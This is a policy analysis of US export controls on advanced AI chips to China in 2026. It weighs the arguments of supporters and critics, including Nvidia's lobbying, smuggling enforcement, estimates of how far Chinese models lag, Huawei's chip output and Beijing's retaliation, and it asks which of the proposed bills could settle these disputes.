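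Supporters see enforcement as the cheapest remedy because companies that already obey the law lose nothing. Prosecutors value the alleged Super Micro scheme at $2.5 billion, more than ten times BIS's 2026 budget. Feith thinks chipmaking machines may matter more than anything else. Finished chips give China computing power now, but the machines would let it make its own chips for years.

Several conservative groups agree with him. American Compass and Heritage Action signed the August letter that the Foundation for American Innovation sent to House leaders. The signatories also argued that every advanced chip sold to China is one that an American or allied company can't have. Chips are scarce. Manufacturers are short of both factory capacity and high-bandwidth memory, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

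Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, has pressed senators to cut off exports of advanced chips and other components to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban*. Anthropic argues for the policy on security grounds and also has a commercial interest in it, because it competes with Chinese developers.

### Why Nvidia and its allies object

Huang told senators that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. But he also wants the rest of the world to build its AI on American technology. The White House and its AI adviser David Sacks have taken his side. They argue that China will be slower to develop its own chips if it depends on American ones.

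Software is the main reason to take seriously the argument that a ban on Nvidia would help Huawei. Engineers write programs for the chips they have, and most of them know Nvidia's tools. As long as Chinese laboratories can buy Nvidia chips, Huawei has few demanding customers to find the faults in its software and pay for its next design. If the United States bans Nvidia from selling in China, those laboratories will have to use Huawei's chips and help improve them. Chinese companies could later sell the improved chips in other countries.

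The industry also worries about losing buyers outside China. In September 2026, trade associations led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the location-tracking bill. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes their warning that even "creating the impression" of more government control over American technology does harm. A government in the Gulf might choose another supplier because it suspected that Washington could watch its data centre, whether or not the tracker could do that.

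The argument about lost revenue depends on which sales Congress would stop. H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Nvidia no longer forecasts any, so losing them permanently would do the company little harm. The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are worth far more, an estimated $44 billion to $62 billion a year according to Jefferies. Limits on chipmaking machines would mostly affect foreign firms, and the Dutch government has objected on ASML's behalf.

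Nvidia's record makes its case harder to accept. Its chief executive now says that Americans should be served first. Yet in 2025 the company helped defeat the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Nvidia might reply that it supports the principle but opposed a badly written rule. It has also said that the Chinese military hasn't bought its chips, but Feith cites a Reuters report that Super Micro's buyers included two universities close to the Chinese military, both on the Entity List. Both statements could be true, but the military might benefit either way.

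Nvidia's allies include some conservatives outside the technology industry, such as Tiahrt, who wants Congress to keep chip limits out of the defence bill.

### Those who want more than reports and reviews

Other critics accept the aim of the controls but think the administration is the main problem. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". Warren wants Congress to set the policy by law so that the president can't trade it away in talks with Beijing. At the December hearing, she said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk and "why our government let him do that", according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

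Scissors and Wong (2026) make a similar complaint in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute. They argue that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" that China exploits.

This is a serious objection to the August package. Even if Congress learned through the China AI Power Report Act exactly how many H200s had reached ByteDance, BIS could still license the next shipment.

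The White House rejects the premise. Spokesman Kush Desai told Roll Call that the administration had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", and that the Biden administration had let critical technology go abroad. Nvidia legally sold chips to China under Biden, including the H20. But the H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20 on BIS's measure, so the two administrations' policies are not equivalent.

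In December, party leaders agreed to include three of the stronger bills in the defence bill and left out the four August bills. This weakened one possible argument for the August bills, that a modest law is better than a strong one that never passes. It was a good argument while Nvidia was still winning in Congress.

### Beijing's position and the threat of retaliation

In a statement quoted by Roll Call, the Chinese government says that measures like the chip bills "would severely undermine the international economic and trade order" and disrupt global chip supply chains. But Beijing has restricted the same trade itself, holding back H200 imports for much of 2026 after Washington had approved them. A government can want the right to buy foreign chips and still want its companies to buy Chinese ones without contradicting itself, but Beijing's conduct makes it hard to believe that open trade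 is its main concern.

Critics of the controls have good evidence that China will retaliate. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States a day after BIS tightened its chip rules. Its rare-earth controls of October 2025, which came before the truce that suspended the affiliates rule, could have cut off magnets to American manufacturers that have never sold anything to SMIC.

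Feith draws the opposite lesson from the affiliates rule. He says the administration shelved a sensible measure because of threats from Beijing. If threats work, Beijing has a reason to make more. We can't tell from this episode which side is right, because the truce also covered tariffs and other matters, and nobody knows what China would have done if BIS had kept the rule.

The four August bills would give China little to retaliate against, since they don't stop any sales. A rule based on the ADVERSARIES review might stop some, which would give China more reason to retaliate.

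### Have the chip limits held back Chinese models?

Supporters point out that the best models are still American. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Critics point out that Chinese models are close behind. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, as Caixin Global (2026) reported.

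These findings are compatible. Suppose the best model scores 75 on a test and the leading models have been gaining two points every six months. A model that scores 73 is then 2.7 percent behind in performance and six months behind in time. The lag in months is usually more informative, because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum score.

Several groups have estimated how far Chinese AI lags behind American AI. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre, compared one Chinese model with the leading American models. Epoch AI (2026) and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

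| Comparison | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average; between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
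| Open-weight and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The lag is larger on private tests, probably because developers can train their models on material that resembles the public tests. So the higher figures are more likely to reflect general ability accurately.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, seems to have narrowed the gap between Chinese and American AI without closing it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the gap might have collapsed. K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the company's flagship until June, on a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and it cost 40 percent less. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 but Anthropic's newer Fable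 5 on only 12. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, then found K3 well below the newest models at cyberattack tasks.

A rough calculation suggests that Chinese developers do much better than would be expected from their compute. By ChinaTalk's count and Epoch's world total, China has about a tenth as much compute inside its borders as the rest of the world has. World sales of AI compute double every nine months, and a tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, so if models depended on national compute alone, China's would be about two and a half years behind. Adding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad reduces the figure to about two years, but the measured lag is closer to seven months.

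The calculation is crude, because a laboratory trains its best model on a small part of a country's chips. China could put a larger share of its compute into a few projects. Its developers may also use chips more efficiently, or save compute by following methods that American laboratories tested first. Some use distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Feith says Chinese laboratories do this "at scale". Still, DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei chips is fairly direct evidence that a shortage of Nvidia chips can delay a model.

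K3 could support either side. The Foundation for American Innovation letter cites reports that Moonshot trained K3 on restricted Blackwell chips, at least partly in China. If those reports are right, K3's success shows what Chinese engineers can do when the controls fail, and supporters can use this to argue for stricter enforcement. Critics can reply that controls that fail this often aren't holding anyone back.

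We don't know how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, after the first chip rules, so it doesn't cover any period without them. American companies also had far more money than Chinese ones. The Stanford report puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global. Some of the seven-month lag would probably remain even if Nvidia could sell China any chip.

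### Have they sped up Chinese chipmaking?

Epoch estimates that Huawei's output of AI chips nearly doubles from 2025 to 2026, which fits the critics' prediction. But about a third of the 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei can't easily replace, so some of the growth is temporary.

Supporters say Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. Feith says that the Ascend 950PR, Huawei's latest chip at the time of his testimony, still lagged Nvidia's H100 from 2022. This is good evidence that China isn't catching up, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, because Huawei could be improving faster than it would have without the controls while Nvidia improves faster still.

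Feith's better argument is that Beijing builds up its industries whether or not Washington restricts them. China came to make its own solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles, drones and high-speed trains, and to dominate some of those industries, without comparable American controls. It created a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rules. Chips may still be a special case, because Huawei's needed some protection from Nvidia's, while Chinese solar panels are cheap and good enough for Chinese companies to choose them anyway.

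Two kinds of export control affect Chinese chipmakers in opposite ways, though both sides tend to speak of them as one policy. Limits on Nvidia's sales give Huawei customers, which should speed up Chinese chipmaking, while limits on chipmaking machines make it harder for SMIC to produce what those customers want. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China since 2019, and Feith considers this the clearest success of the controls. But China still buys large quantities of less advanced equipment from Japanese and Dutch companies, and from American companies that export from other countries. Some of SMIC's growth therefore comes from gaps in the controls on machines, regardless of how the chip limits affected demand.

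According to the dependence argument, access to Nvidia chips weakens Huawei, so Chinese companies should have bought H200s and fewer Ascends when H200 sales reopened in 2026. This couldn't be tested for most of the year because Beijing restricted imports. Feith suggests that some officials wanted to force laboratories to use Huawei chips, while others were holding out for Blackwells or already had better chips through smuggling and rented data centres.

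This weakens Nvidia's argument, since selling chips can't keep China dependent if its government limits how many it buys. The 2014 fund shows that Beijing's distrust of American suppliers is older than the chip controls, though the controls may well have deepened it. Nvidia's allies could argue that Beijing stopped relying on those suppliers because of the controls, which came before its import limits. The evidence can't separate the effect of the controls from that of Chinese subsidies, foreign machines and Beijing's import limits, all of which grew or changed over the same years. The controls have probably helped Huawei find customers, but there is little sign that they have helped it make better chips than it otherwise could.

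### Would better enforcement change much?

NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) gives an example of what faster enforcement might do. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, at least five months after Huang learned of the investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If it did divert chips, a faster investigation could have stopped some of the shipments.

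On ChinaTalk's central figures, enforcement could have reduced the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad, by at most about 16 percent. That assumes the government had caught every smuggler from the start and the buyers had found no other source. If Chinese companies' compute grows as fast as world sales, doubling every nine months, they would make up the difference in a little over two months. With the lowest estimate of smuggling it would take about three weeks, and with the highest about eight months.

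The real effect on the total would be smaller, because a laboratory that couldn't buy smuggled chips would often rent compute or buy legal chips. But smugglers concentrate on the chips that China can't get legally. A few thousand Blackwells in one cluster could matter more to Moonshot's next model than many times that number of older chips spread among other companies, and an average wouldn't show this difference.

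Legal sales can cancel the benefit of curbing smuggling. Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in its third quarter. If these were all H200s, at an assumed price of about $30,000 each, it sold about 80,000 chips. ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling in 2025 works out to an average of 78,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, and an H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent. Licensed sales in Nvidia's third quarter may therefore have supplied about as much compute as smugglers did in an average quarter of 2025.

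This supports Warren and Schumer. While BIS was approving sales on that scale, perfect enforcement would have changed where Chinese companies got their chips more than how many they had. Rented compute, the largest item in ChinaTalk's count, strengthens their argument. Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, listed remote access alongside smuggling in his opening statement at the December hearing.

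But conditions changed in November, when Nvidia stopped its H200 sales and BIS's rule on remote access took effect. If both changes last, smuggling will make up a larger share of China's remaining access to advanced chips, and enforcement will matter more than it did in August. Enforcement will also be harder, because applying the new rule means finding out who is using a data centre in Johor and who owns that customer, which is more difficult than inspecting a shipment.

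Better data on cases wouldn't be enough to determine how much enforcement achieves. If BIS brought twice as many cases next year, agents might be catching a larger share of smugglers, or more people might be smuggling. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because nobody records the shipments that distributors were too afraid to send.

### Which disputes the four bills could help to settle

The China AI Power Report Act would help most with the argument over Chinese models. The secretaries could trace the chips used for each model and establish whether Moonshot trained K3 on smuggled Blackwells, which matters more to the policy than narrowing the estimate of the lag by another month. Four consecutive reports would also show whether Chinese progress slowed after the November rule, but not what would have happened without it, since other things will change in the same years.

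The most useful requirement on chipmaking is to trace the machines in Chinese factories. If SMIC's new capacity used mainly Dutch and Japanese equipment, Congress would have a good reason to prioritize the MATCH Act over further limits on Nvidia. If most of the equipment was Chinese, the critics' warning about self-sufficiency would look much stronger.

The ADVERSARIES Act would measure purchases by US affiliates, which none of the published estimates counts separately. The ten-year limit and the BIS STRENGTH Act could also produce information, though that isn't their purpose. Under the ten-year limit, older cases could reveal how past schemes worked. Under the BIS STRENGTH Act, an engineer who had run a large data centre could tell BIS whether a customer's order made sense for its stated business.

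The bills don't resolve the trade dispute. A report by the secretaries of commerce and state can't establish how much of the magnet supply or of ASML's business Congress should risk for a few months' lead in AI, or whether Beijing would carry out its next threat. The bills also don't settle who should decide how much to risk. Warren wants Congress to decide by law, the White House wants to keep the decision with the president, and both could cite the same report.
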